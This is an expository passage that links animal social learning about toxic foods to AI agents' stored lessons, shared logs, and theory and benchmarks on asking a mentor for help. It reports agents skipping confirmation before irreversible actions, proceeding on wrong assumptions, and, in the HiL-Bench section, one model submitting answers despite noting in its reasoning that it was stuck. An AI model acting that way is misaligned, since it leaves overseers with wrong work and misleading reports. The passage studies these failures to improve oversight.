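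Agents still performed better with lessons from failures than with lessons from successes, and best with both. The researchers also linked each lesson to the full record of the attempt behind it, so that the agent could check the evidence. This reduced the rate of new failures from 9.3% to 7.1% in the crafting game, but only from 9.4% to 8.9% in the science experiments.

One case closely resembles the hot stove effect. After a failed attempt, the system stored a lesson that ruled out a valid crafting procedure. An agent that had only the lessons followed this one and failed. An agent that could open the records found an earlier attempt in which the procedure had worked, and it completed the task.

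### Lessons that reproduce themselves

A wrong lesson can also generate new evidence for itself. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle in which an agent follows a faulty rule, the system records what the agent did, and the next round of lessons comes partly from those records. The error can then reappear even if someone has deleted the original rule.

The researchers compared agents that stored their lessons with agents that wrote new lessons from the raw records for each task and discarded those lessons afterwards. The table shows the share of new tasks each agent completed.

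| Model | Tasks | Lessons discarded | Lessons kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | Household | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | Online shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Household | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Online shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding lessons helped in all four cases, but by only 3.3 points for the stronger model on household tasks. The comparison shows that keeping lessons did harm, but self-reproducing errors may not have caused all of it, because old lessons might also have distracted the agents or failed to fit the new tasks.

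Agents can also apply a good lesson too widely. *The Memory Trap* (2026) found that memories of harmless conversations could make an agent criticise sound arguments. They could also make it reckless. For example, when a user said there was no need to check on one occasion, the agent took this as a general rule never to ask for confirmation. On a live server, an action taken without confirmation could be irreversible.

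*The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes a simulated agent that keeps taking a long detour because it remembers something bad on the short route. The paper argues for deliberately retesting what such an agent avoids. Retesting is much safer for a software agent than for a rat. Suppose a clean-up command once deleted files that had no backup, and the agent stored the lesson "never run this command". An engineer can open the log, see that the missing backup was the real problem, and run the command on a copy of the server. If the copy includes everything the command could affect, the engineer can retest the command at full scale.

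## Learning from what others have tried

A rat that is unsure whether a food is safe can learn from a companion that has already eaten it, so the companion takes the risk of trying it first. Researchers call the animal that has eaten the food the demonstrator and the animal that learns from it the observer.

### A preference from a companion's breath

A rat choosing between two unfamiliar foods prefers the one eaten by a rat it has just met. Galef and Wigmore, in *Transfer of information concerning distant foods*, found that this happened even when they anaesthetised the rat that had eaten and separated the two animals with wire mesh, so that rat only has to breathe. The other rat learns from the smell of the food combined with carbon disulphide, a compound in rat breath, and can do so even while it is itself under anaesthesia.

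Agee and Monfils (2018) ran the standard experiment with 16 pairs of cage-mates in *Effect of demonstrator reliability and recency of last demonstration*. The demonstrator went without food for about a day, then had half an hour with chow flavoured with cinnamon or cocoa. It spent the next 15 or 30 minutes with the observer, which then had 18 hours alone with a bowl of each flavour.

The six observers that spent 30 minutes with their demonstrator clearly preferred its food. On average, that food's share of their meal was about 1.6 standard deviations above half, a large effect. Of the ten that spent only 15 minutes, seven took more than 60% of their meal from the demonstrator's food, but the group's average was only about 0.45 standard deviations above half and was not statistically significant.

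A larger group gives a better idea of how reliable the effect is. Galef, Whiskin and Horn (1999), in *What observer rats don't learn about foods from demonstrator rats*, let each of 30 observers meet two rats, one that had eaten plain chow and one that had eaten cinnamon or cocoa chow. Their results imply that a randomly chosen observer from the cinnamon group would have eaten a larger share of cinnamon than a randomly chosen observer from the cocoa group about 76% of the time, compared with 50% if meeting the demonstrator had no effect.

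These preferences can last for months in a rat that lives alone, but foraging with other rats can remove them. Damphousse (2019) gave rats a preference for cinnamon or cocoa, then let them forage repeatedly for both foods with a partner that had either the same preference or the opposite one. The rats ended up indifferent between the two foods, unlike rats that had eaten both foods in their cages for the same length of time.

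### Companions that are ill

In 1983, Galef, Wigmore and Kennett reported in *A failure to find socially mediated taste aversion learning in Norway rats* that rats did not avoid a new food after smelling it on a sick companion, even though the illness was a good reason to avoid it. The companions had eaten the food, received an injection of lithium chloride and met the other rats while ill. In experiments of this kind, a sick rat is about as effective as a healthy one at passing on a preference for a food it has eaten.

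Rats do not seem to connect a companion's illness with what the companion ate, although they seem to have all the abilities they would need to do so. They can identify a food on another rat's breath, and they can learn to avoid that food if they fall ill themselves after smelling it. They also react to illness in others. Rats that drank a liquid while caged with a poisoned partner later avoided that liquid. In *A new experimental rat model of nocebo‐related nausea*, rats that had once felt nauseous showed some signs of nausea when they watched a nauseous companion.

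Meeting a sick companion can even weaken a rat's protective aversion. In *Further evidence that Norway rats do not socially transmit learned aversions*, Galef, McQuoid and Whiskin taught observer rats to avoid an unfamiliar food, then had them meet poisoned demonstrators that had eaten it. The observers' aversion became much weaker. A wild rat that had survived a poisoned bait might therefore go back to it after smelling it on a companion sickened by it.

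In one experiment, however, rats later avoided the food that a sick rat had eaten. Kuan and Colwill (1997), in *Demonstration of a socially transmitted taste-aversion in the rat*, put each observer rat with two demonstrators for 15 minutes. One demonstrator had eaten cocoa food and the other cinnamon food, and one of the two was ill. Three later experiments with a very similar design found no such avoidance, so if rats can learn aversions this way, they do so only under conditions that nobody has yet identified.

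Observers ignore other useful information too. Galef, Whiskin and Horn fed some demonstrators a diet without protein, and these rats lost 14.7% of their body weight, compared with 3.1% for rats on a protein-rich diet. Observers that met one demonstrator from each group showed no significant preference for the better-fed rat's food. Observers also did not favour the food of a demonstrator that had eaten from a plentiful supply over the food of one that had finished a small portion.

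Rats also don't seem to trust a companion less after its food has made them ill. In another experiment by the same researchers, observers fell ill after eating one demonstrator's food and stayed well after eating another's. When both demonstrators later returned smelling of new foods, the observers trusted them equally. Agee and Monfils found the same with 24 observers. In a further test, rats that had fallen ill after copying a companion were just as ready to copy again, but there were only three rats in each group. The researchers calculated that they would need about 150 rats to test for an effect as small as the one they saw. They suggest that an observer may not notice that its preference came from another rat.

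### A simulation of why rats ignore illness

Ignoring such an obvious warning looks like a costly mistake. Noble, Todd and Tuci (2001), in *Explaining Social Learning of Food Preferences without Aversions*, used a simulation to find out when it would be one. Up to 500 simulated rats lived in 25 nests and foraged at 50 sites. One food type in ten was toxic, and new types kept replacing old ones, so no rat lived long enough to meet them all. Four inherited traits controlled how a rat learned:

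- how readily it ate new food
- whether it smelled its nest-mates' breath
- how many nest-mates it smelled
- whether it distinguished sick nest-mates from healthy ones, and so learned to avoid a sick rat's food

Rats that ate well had more young, which inherited their traits with occasional mutations. The researchers varied lethality, meaning the chance that a toxic meal killed the rat rather than making it ill. They ran the simulation ten times at each of 21 levels of lethality, for more than 80 generations each time. Three patterns evolved:

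| Lethality | Eating new food | Smelling nest-mates | Avoiding a sick rat's food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.3 | Almost always | Rarely | Rarely |
| About 0.4 | Much less often | Almost all rats | Almost all rats |
| Above about 0.55 | Very rarely | Almost all rats | Rarely |

At low lethality, the rats could learn about foods for themselves with little risk. As lethality rose, this became more dangerous, until poison caused about 80% of all deaths. Just beyond that point, copying became the main way they learned. At high lethality, the rats behaved like real Norway rats: they were reluctant to eat anything new, copied their companions and ignored signs of illness.

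This kind of copying is fairly safe when toxic foods are usually deadly, because rats that die don't return to the nest to be copied. Suppose 100 rats each try a different new food, and ten of the foods are toxic. If the toxins never kill, all 100 rats return and ten of them smell of a toxic food, so a rat that copies a returning rat at random has a 10% chance of picking up a preference for poison. If the toxins kill nine times out of ten, on average 91 rats return and only one smells of a toxic food, so the chance falls to about 1%.

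Checking for illness also uses energy and leads to mistakes. In the simulation, staying alive used 1 unit of energy a day, and the ability to tell sick rats from healthy ones used another 0.2. The rats made mistakes in 5% of their judgements. At a lethality of 0.4, about 3.3 of every 1,000 rats returning to the nest were sick. If a rat smelled 1,000 such nest-mates and all their foods were new to it, it would correctly reject about three toxic foods and wrongly reject about 50 foods from healthy rats. Checking was still worthwhile at this lethality. With fewer sick rats, a rat would correctly reject fewer toxic foods but wrongly reject almost the same number of foods from healthy rats.

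To test this explanation, Noble and colleagues added sick rats to the nests whenever fewer than 3.3 per 1,000 were sick. The ability to recognise illness then evolved even when every toxic meal was fatal. In a separate test, preventing rats from wrongly rejecting good food somewhat widened the range of lethality over which the ability evolved. The shortage of sick rats therefore mattered more than these mistaken rejections. Removing the energy costs also widened the range considerably, but nobody knows what those costs are for a real rat.

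The explanation works only if poisoned rats die quickly. When Noble and colleagues let fatally poisoned rats in the simulation return to the nest and show symptoms before dying, recognising illness was beneficial up to the highest lethality levels. We don't know how quickly natural toxins kill wild rats. If they kill slowly, the simulation cannot explain why real rats ignore sick companions. If they kill quickly, ignoring sick companions suited rats in the past but now helps pest controllers, because modern poisons kill slowly and a poisoned rat can pass on a preference for the bait before it dies.

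### Birds that learn from disgust

Red-winged blackbirds can learn to avoid an unpalatable food after watching another bird react to it once, and day-old chicks have a similar ability. Noble and colleagues suggest that these species may encounter moderately toxic foods, which leave many sick or disgusted companions to learn from. Testing this would be very difficult because it would require measuring how deadly the food was in each species' evolutionary past.

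In *Social learning within and across predator species reduces attacks*, Hämäläinen, Mappes and colleagues (2020) tested wild-caught blue tits and great tits with paper packets of almond like those described earlier. A square marked the bitter packets and a cross marked the plain ones. Before foraging, some birds watched an 80-second film of a blue tit or a great tit tasting a square packet, wiping its beak and shaking its head. A control group saw only the packets. Each bird then ate 16 packets in each of four trials over two days.

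Watching the film reduced the number of bitter packets a bird ate, but didn't change which kind it attacked first. Based on the researchers' statistical model, an adult control bird would eat about 8.6 bitter packets out of 16 in the first trial. A bird that had watched its own species would eat about 6.8, and one that had watched the other species about 7.3.

Over all four trials, the effect was much clearer in blue tits than in great tits, although the researchers had expected great tits to make more use of the films. Watching another blue tit lowered a blue tit's odds of choosing a bitter packet next by about 60%, and watching a great tit lowered them by about 45%. For great tits, the reductions were about 27% and 24%, and neither was statistically significant. The blue tits' result is striking because blue tits in a preliminary test preferred squares, so the birds that watched the film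 had to overcome that preference.

The control film contained no bird, which leaves some doubt about what the observers learned. They may have recognised disgust, or they may have avoided squares because another bird was already eating them and looked like a competitor.

### Wild tits and coloured almonds

Birds have more distractions in a wood than in front of a screen. *Social transmission in the wild can reduce predation pressure on novel prey* (Hämäläinen, Hoppitt and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in an English wood where most of the blue tits and great tits carried electronic tags. The researchers put pairs of feeders at three places. One feeder in each pair held normal-tasting almond flakes of one colour, and the other held flakes of a second colour soaked in a bitter chemical. The researchers swapped the feeders' positions daily so that the birds had to learn the colour.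 They repeated the experiment with three pairs of colours and recorded 191 tagged birds, three-quarters of them juveniles. Within eight days, fewer than one visit in ten was to the bitter almonds.

To find out whether birds had learned from each other, the researchers needed to know who had seen what. They could not watch every meal, so they estimated it from the birds' usual company:

bad meals a bird probably saw = Σ (another bird's visits to the bitter feeder × association with that bird)

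The sum covers every other bird in the network. The association between two birds is roughly the number of feeding groups that contained both, divided by the number that contained either. If 20 groups contained at least one of the two birds and six contained both, their association is 0.3. If one of them made ten visits to the bitter feeder, the other probably saw about three.

Birds that had probably seen others eat more bitter almonds were less likely to choose the colour that marked them. This held for all three pairs of colours, and birds learned more from their close associates than from birds in general. Seeing others eat good almonds had a weaker and less consistent effect. The birds learned from both species, and in at least one of the three experiments they learned more from adults than from juveniles.

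The researchers then made the bitter blue almonds taste normal. Birds began to return to them on the first day, and after nine days they visited the blue feeder as often as the other one. The order in which they returned also followed the network. By the best model's estimate, 68% of the birds went back after seeing an adult feed there and none did so because of a juvenile, although the true figure for juveniles could be as high as 35%.

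Learning from others can help animals escape the hot stove effect, in which an animal that avoids a food after a bad meal never learns that the food is good. In a flock, one bird's second try can inform all the others, so only a few have to risk another bad meal. But a bird that follows an adult to blue almonds relies on all blue almonds being equally safe. If harmless prey and toxic prey look alike and live side by side, a companion's good meal may encourage the observer to eat the toxic kind.

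### How a young orangutan builds its diet

Primates also pick up food aversions from their group. In one wild population, vervet monkeys learned from their companions to avoid an unpalatable food. Researchers had already trained most of those companions to avoid it. For great apes, the best evidence is about which foods they learn to eat.

A wild adult orangutan at Suaq Balimbing in Sumatra eats about 250 kinds of food. A young orangutan stays with its mother until it is about eight. It follows her to feeding places, eats near her and peers at her, watching closely as she handles food. Kukofka, Young and colleagues (2025) found that young orangutans, both in zoos and in the wild, peer mostly at older individuals.

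In *Culture is critical in driving orangutan diet development past individual potentials*, Howard-Spink, Tennie and colleagues (2025) built a simulation from 12 years of observations, because nobody could raise wild orangutans without company to see what they would fail to learn. Each simulated ape started with no known foods and visited about 27 feeding places a day until it was 15. When it came across an unfamiliar food, its chance of exploring it depended on its age and company. Once it had explored a food often enough to learn how to eat it, the food joined its diet. The researchers counted a diet as adult-like if it reached 223 foods, or 90% of the adult number.

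They simulated 250 apes under each of three conditions:

| Social learning available | Average foods at 15 | Apes reaching an adult-like diet |
|---|---|---|
| Following others, close company and peering | 226 | 78.4% |
| Following others and close company | 214 | 1.6% |
| Following others only | 154 | None |

With all three kinds of social learning, the apes that succeeded did so at an average age of 7.5, close to the age at which wild orangutans become independent. Without peering, the apes lost an average of only 12 foods, or about 5% of their diet, but this put most of them just below the threshold. The fall from 78.4% to 1.6% therefore overstates how much peering mattered. Close company had a much larger effect and accounted for about another 60 foods.

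The simulation also assumes that peering causes the exploration that follows it. Wild apes explored foods in 68% of the hours after peering and 34% of the hours before. Some may have been about to explore anyway, which would make peering less important than it is in the model. But the model may also underestimate social learning, because the simulated apes learned nothing about preparing food from watching others.

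No simulated food was poisonous, so the study measures how company broadens a diet, not how many deaths it prevents. Company may also prevent some deaths. Howard-Spink and colleagues note that orangutans returning to the wild after human care sometimes explore more, which puts them at risk from toxic plants. They add that some primates released into unfamiliar habitats have died from feeding mistakes. Orangutans that migrate to a new area can learn from the residents. In *Orangutan males make increased use of social learning opportunities*, Mörchen, Luhn and colleagues (2024) found that migrant males peered more when food was plentiful and when they were close to local orangutans.

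### When copying spreads mistakes

A mother orangutan is a good guide to which foods are safe because she has eaten the same ones for years in the same forest, and any serious harm would probably have shown by now. A rat that ate a strange grain an hour ago is a much poorer guide, but other rats find the smell of the grain on its breath just as convincing.

The main danger in copying others is that a poison may act slowly. Suppose each rat that eats a bait leads two others to eat it the next day. If the bait kills within an hour, the first rat dies before any others copy it. If it takes two days, seven rats have eaten it by the time the first one dies, and if it takes three days, 15 have. An observer could protect itself by copying only companions that ate the food several days ago and are still well. It couldn't identify that food by smelling their breath, though, because the smell would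 have faded.

The number of companions eating a food can also mislead. If ten rats smell of the same grain but nine of them started eating it because of the first, their choices were not independent. Their survival is still some evidence that the grain is safe, but not much. If the grain kills 5% of the rats that eat it, there is a 60% chance that all ten survive. An observer in the nest also meets only the rats that came home, so if 20 ate the grain and ten died in the field, the observer smells the same ten healthy companions.

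### Shared records among AI agents

AI agents can share experience in far more detail than rats can. One agent's log, including the commands it ran, the error messages and the result, can go straight into another agent's input. An agent that has never used a particular server can start with the records of a thousand runs by others, if someone has stored them.

The warnings in the 2026 work on stored lessons, described earlier, matter more when many agents read the same memory, because a false lesson can then reach all of them at once instead of harming only one agent's work. If an entry wrongly describes a destructive clean-up command as safe, thousands of agents may run it the same afternoon. A bad food preference among rats spreads more slowly because it passes by smell from one rat to another, which leaves some time for the first rats that eat the food to die before the preference spreads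 further.

Agreement among agents is also weaker evidence if they run on the same model, because they may all make the same mistake. Ten copies may overlook the same missing backup and record a success. Their agreement is then closer to one opinion than to ten, as it is when nine rats copy the first.

A shared store could also help with the opposite mistake. If one agent has ruled out a useful command after a single bad run, another agent's record of many good runs can correct it, as an adult tit's visit to the blue feeder did for its companions. But the second agent must have run the command under similar conditions, because even a thousand successes on servers with backups are weak evidence of what will happen on a server without them.

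These arguments are based on how such records work, and they need testing. The stored-lesson experiments mostly measured how many tasks agents completed. To find out whether sharing records prevents irreversible errors, researchers would need to give agents tasks in which a hidden hazard ends the run, then compare how many agents trigger it with and without access to other agents' records.

### Failures that leave no record

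A rat that dies in the field can't return to warn other rats, and an agent's worst failure can go unrecorded in the same way. Suppose that 1,000 agents run a command and 20 of them wipe the servers they are working on, including their own logs. The store then holds 980 successes and no failures. An agent that reads it would estimate the risk as near zero, when it is 2%.

The remedy is to record each action before it happens. The agent, or the software that runs it, writes an entry to a separate system that the agent cannot change, and adds the result afterwards. In the example, the store would contain 1,000 attempts and 980 results. Some of the 20 missing results might have harmless causes, such as a lost network connection. If similar commands normally leave two results in every 1,000 missing, about 18 of the 20 need another explanation, and an engineer should look for it before more agents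 run the command.

A missing result is only one kind of gap. To be useful to an agent that wasn't there, a shared record of harm would need to contain:

- the exact action and its target, along with conditions that might matter, such as permissions and backups
- every attempt, including the successful ones, so that a reader can calculate how often the harm occurs
- results from later checks, because a deleted file may go unnoticed for weeks
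- whether the agent chose the action independently or copied it from an earlier entry
- evidence for the supposed cause, so that someone can correct the entry if it blames the wrong command

Even complete records may teach an agent little if failures are very rare. In Noble and colleagues' simulation, rats stopped paying attention to illness when they hardly ever met a sick companion. An agent trained on shared logs in which 999 of every 1,000 runs end well could likewise ignore the warnings, because it would lose very little reward in training by doing so. The researchers restored the rats' attention by keeping a minimum number of sick rats in the nests. Developers could try to ensure that training always includes some failures, as intrinsic fear does with its permanent store of dangerous states.

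Unlike rats, AI agents can also learn from an investigation after a fatal mistake. When an agent destroys a server, an engineer can investigate and write the report that the agent could not, whereas no rat tries to find out what a dead rat ate. A shared record still cannot protect the first agent to try a harmful action. That agent would have to hold back or ask a mentor.

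## Asking for help: what has been proved about learning agents

An agent that explores a dangerous world alone and never stops will eventually make a fatal mistake, unless it loses the ability to make one. Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved this for a very broad class of learners in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020). An agent that can ask a mentor for help has better prospects, but the proofs of this depend on assumptions about the mentor and the world that are hard to meet in practice.

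### Why thorough exploration ends in destruction

Cohen and colleagues studied asymptotically optimal agents. Such an agent eventually does as well as possible from wherever it finds itself, in every environment that a computer program could simulate. This standard is lenient in one way, because an agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal if nothing it could do there would help. But the agent must meet the standard in every such environment, including very strange ones.

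The theorem also assumes that no course of action in the real environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever, which the researchers call the "No Heaven" assumption. It follows that, for any event the agent has a real chance of causing, with probability 1 either the event happens or the agent loses the ability to cause it. This includes the agent's own destruction. An agent that can no longer destroy itself has probably lost most of its other abilities too, since, for example, any agent that can drive a car can also crash it. The researchers call such an agent incapacitated.

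To see how the proof works, suppose that an agent often has the chance to run a command that destroys it one time in 1,000:

1. Assume that the agent runs the command five times and then never again.
2. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the sixth run, and from then on gives the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent's experience is the same in both environments, so it would also stop after five runs in the second one and miss that reward.
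4. An asymptotically optimal agent has to do well in the second environment too, so it cannot stop after five runs. The same argument rules out stopping after any other number.

The agent therefore keeps running the command, and its chance of survival falls towards zero, as it does for an animal that keeps trying risky foods. The proof needs the No Heaven assumption because an agent that already receives nearly maximal reward forever would gain nothing from the second environment. A similar result holds for agents whose performance only has to become optimal on average.

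An agent can avoid this fate by accepting that it may never find the best policy. Cohen and colleagues describe an example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another may start giving 1 at some unknown time or may never give anything. An agent that weighs possible gains against the reward it gives up should try the uncertain action at the start. But if it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the action will ever give a reward falls below 1%, and further attempts are no longer worth the lost reward. The agent may then miss the higher reward forever, as in the hot stove effect, but it also stops taking the risk.

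### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. When it has a lot to learn, it tends to let the mentor choose its actions for a while. Otherwise it takes the actions it expects to earn the most reward.

Mentee starts with a set of possible environments and a set of policies that the mentor might be following, and gives each a probability. It then estimates how much those probabilities would change if the mentor took over for one step, two steps and so on. The larger the expected change, the more likely Mentee is to hand over control. In a simple case where an agent is learning how often an action succeeds, the expected change from one more trial is about a tenth as large after 100 trials as after ten.

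The chance that Mentee hands over to the mentor falls to zero in the long run, because there is only a finite amount for it to learn. Its performance also comes to match or exceed the mentor's, because by then it can accurately predict what the mentor's policy would earn and would adopt that policy if its own were worse.

The researchers tested Mentee on a grid of 100 squares. Some squares gave rewards, and each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap that deducted 30 points a step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor and than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed over to the mentor on about 6.7% of its steps.

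The proof covers Mentee's long-run performance. Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and Mentee can still destroy itself when it exploits what it has learned, if it draws a wrong conclusion. The full theoretical version has to consider every environment that a program could simulate, which no practical computer could do.

### Why the total risk has to vanish

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues measure an agent by its chance of getting through a whole run without a catastrophe, meaning any harm that nobody can repair. If μ*ₜ* is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step *t*, given that none has happened so far, then

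chance of surviving the run = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ*ₜ*, multiplied over all *T* steps

The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of surviving minus its own.

The usual goal, an average regret per step that approaches zero, gives little protection against catastrophe. Suppose the risk of catastrophe at each step is 1 divided by the number of steps in the run. The risk per step then approaches zero as runs get longer, from 0.1% in a run of 1,000 steps to 0.0001% in a run of a million, but the chance of a catastrophe at some point in the run stays at about 63%. With a risk of one in a billion per step, the chance over a million steps would be only 0.1%.

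Plaut and colleagues therefore require total regret to approach zero as runs get longer, so an agent that expects a longer run has to be more careful from the beginning. The abstention algorithm described earlier, by contrast, allows larger losses in longer runs.

The agent in this model cannot observe how risky its actions are. It learns only by asking a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation.

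### When help is not enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which an agent asks for help falls towards zero, its worst-case chance of causing a catastrophe rises towards 100%, even when its mentor is perfectly safe.

The example arranges all possible cases along a line and cuts the line into short sections. In each section one action is safe and another is slightly risky, and learning which is which in one section doesn't help in the others. In a run of a million steps with 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, the agent has to guess in at least 90% of the sections, and about half of its guesses are wrong. If a wrong guess carries an average risk of one in 40,000, the agent's chance of surviving 450,000 of them is less than one in 50,000.

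The agent can do much better when the mentor's choices follow a pattern. For example, a mentor who deletes every file above a certain age uses a rule with only one unknown number, so each answer settles many other cases. Plaut and colleagues prove that total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help can both approach zero if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. For some classes, they also assume that the cases are not too concentrated in any small range.

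Their algorithm keeps a set of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that have agreed with the mentor. At each step, the agent:

1. Picks a candidate at random, favouring those with more weight, and notes which action it recommends.
2. Finds the most similar case on record in which the mentor took that same action.
3. Asks the mentor if even that case is too different, and otherwise takes the action.

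The agent also asks on a small random share of steps to keep the weights accurate. Step 2 is stricter than checking whether a case is familiar. For example, if the mentor has archived many folders like this one, the agent may archive it without asking, but must ask before deleting it.

The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each one can be. If an agent makes 100 mistakes and each carries at most a 0.001% risk of catastrophe, together they add at most about 0.1% to the total risk.

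### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

In many settings, an agent could avoid catastrophe by doing nothing. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) therefore consider an agent that must also earn reward, in a world that its actions can change permanently. They compare the agent's total reward with the mentor's when each starts from the same state and acts alone. If the mentor reaches a good state and the agent gets stuck in a bad one, the agent keeps losing reward for the rest of the run. By contrast, the stuck agent could still count as asymptotically optimal.

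The goal is sublinear regret, meaning that total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps. For example, if total regret equals the square root of the number of steps, it is 100 after 10,000 steps and 1,000 after a million, so regret per step falls from 0.01 to 0.001. The number of questions should also grow sublinearly, so that the agent asks less and less often.

The proof consists of three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one:

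1. **Learning from fewer answers.** The researchers start with an ordinary algorithm that sees the right answer at every step, in a setting without catastrophes. They let it ask on a random sample of steps and learn only from those. If it asks on a tenth of the steps, the limit on its expected mistakes is ten times the limit for a run one-tenth as long.
2. **Avoiding catastrophe.** They add the similarity check, so that the agent asks whenever it has no similar case to support its intended action. An algorithm that makes few mistakes then becomes one that rarely causes a catastrophe.
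3. **Earning reward.** They use the same algorithm, unchanged, in a world where reward matters. For *T* steps, its lost reward is at most *T* + 1 times its regret in the second problem. If that regret is 0.001 over a million steps, the agent loses at most about 1,000 units out of a possible million.

A harmless agent can be useless, so the third reduction depends on how broad the second guarantee is. The guarantee covers every possible definition of catastrophe in which similar cases carry similar risks, and one such catastrophe is drifting away from the states that the mentor would reach. An agent that avoids them all has to stay close to the mentor's path, and so earns almost as much as the mentor.

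Earlier proofs of this kind assumed a limited number of possible states, so the agent could eventually ask about every one. The 2025 proof allows infinitely many, which is more realistic for an agent that never meets exactly the same situation twice.

### How many questions the guarantee allows

When *n* numbers describe each state, the limits on regret and questions both grow roughly in proportion to

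*T*^((2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2))

Dividing this by *T* gives a rough idea of how often the agent may need to ask. The table ignores constant factors, which could make the true limits much higher or lower.

| Numbers describing each state | Steps with a question in a run of one million | Steps with a question in a run of one trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |
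| 100 | 93% | 87% |

With ten numbers, getting down to 1% would take about 10⁴⁴ steps. Describing a real server takes far more than ten numbers, so in practice the agent could ask for help almost all the time and still meet this guarantee.

The requirement is so heavy because the agent starts with no knowledge and may have to ask about every region of possible states. Plaut and colleagues suggest that giving the agent a set of recorded examples at the start could considerably reduce the number of questions. They also say their algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it takes too much computation. Their model leaves out learning from harm that isn't fatal. They give the example of a person who becomes more careful after serious food poisoning, which is also how a rat learns from a small dose of poison.

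### Whether the mentor is safe

These guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, so an agent with zero regret is exactly as likely to cause a catastrophe as its mentor is. In their paper on avoiding catastrophe, Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes uses of AI need a mentor who is almost always safe. They suggest that without such a mentor, it may be better not to use AI for the task.

The mentor in the proofs shows what they would do, whereas people who supervise AI agents often only approve or reject what the agent proposes. Approval offers less protection because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, a mentor may never take some very dangerous series of actions because it is complicated and unfamiliar, yet may fail to recognise the danger when someone else proposes it. For example, an engineer who would never write a 200-line clean-up script might still approve one.

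### Whether the mentor answers in time

The proofs assume that an answer arrives before the agent has to act. Suppose one person supervises ten agents, each of which takes one step a minute and asks for help on 5% of its steps. The person receives 30 questions an hour. If each takes three minutes to answer, the person can answer only 20 an hour, so the backlog grows by ten questions every hour.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. An agent that lacks information can ask for it, search old records or work on other parts of its task. They show that an agent's own uncertainty is not enough to decide when it should ask. An agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, because it can keep working while it waits. Which question the person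 should answer first depends on all the questions waiting.

One policy for deciding when to ask for help estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, it reduced costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask. Its costs were on average 0.07% above the lowest possible.

In this model, waiting delays the agent but does no damage, and the person's answers are always right. The assumption about waiting fits an agent asking to delete a folder, because the folder can stay where it is until someone replies, but not a car that must brake within a second. The model also leaves out the risk that a supervisor tired by a long queue of requests will start approving them without reading them.

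### Whether the agent can recognise an unfamiliar case

Both papers by Plaut and colleagues assume that what an agent learns in one case carries over to similar ones. If μ(*x*, *y*) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after taking action *y* in case *x*, they require

|μ(*x*, mentor's action for *x*) − μ(*x*, mentor's action for *x*′)| ≤ *L* × distance(*x*, *x*′)

As in the abstention algorithm, *L* limits how quickly results can change with distance. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good description would have to place the two spots far apart.

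The agent does not need to know *L* or have the full description, but it must be able to measure exactly how far each new case is from earlier ones. The researchers compare this ability to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tested how well existing methods work. Agents trained on one set of tasks were tested on unfamiliar versions, such as larger mazes, harder levels of video games and blocks of new colours. At each step, an agent could act alone or accept a penalty to hand control to a simulated expert. It had not practised with the expert beforehand.

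The researchers compared 23 ways of deciding when to hand over control in 19 environments. No method came first in more than three. Handing over at random, with a probability tuned in advance, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. In ten environments, simple measures of the agent's confidence in its next action did significantly better than a detector of unfamiliar inputs.

The score in these tests was the reward earned minus the fees, so an agent could make up for a mistake by doing well elsewhere. Random handovers would be a poor defence against rare irreversible errors, because an agent that hands over on 10% of its steps, regardless of the danger, faces nine out of ten dangerous steps alone. The tests still cast doubt on the similarity check in the proofs, because a method designed to notice unfamiliar cases often did worse than a much simpler one.

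### Language models that do not ask

An agent based on a language model can ask for help in ordinary words, but it often carries on without asking. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or muddled three to five pieces of essential information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Most of these problems became apparent only after the agent had started work. The agent could ask questions of a second language model, which had the missing answers and simulated a person.

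With all the information, the four models tested solved 75% to 89% of the tasks within three attempts. When they had to decide what to ask, they solved 4% to 24%. The drop is partly explained by the need to fill every gap in the information to complete a task. A typical task had four gaps, and an agent that finds each gap 80% of the time would find all four only 41% of the time.

The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex filled only 14% of the gaps in the database tasks, and it usually failed because it went ahead on a wrong assumption. Claude Opus 4.6 filled 61%, but it did not always ask when it noticed a problem. In 45% of one category of its failures, it acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

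Training can improve the questions a model asks. The researchers trained a smaller model with a reward of 0.3 for each useful question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward for the share of gaps it found. The model then asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its performance on programming tasks, and vice versa.

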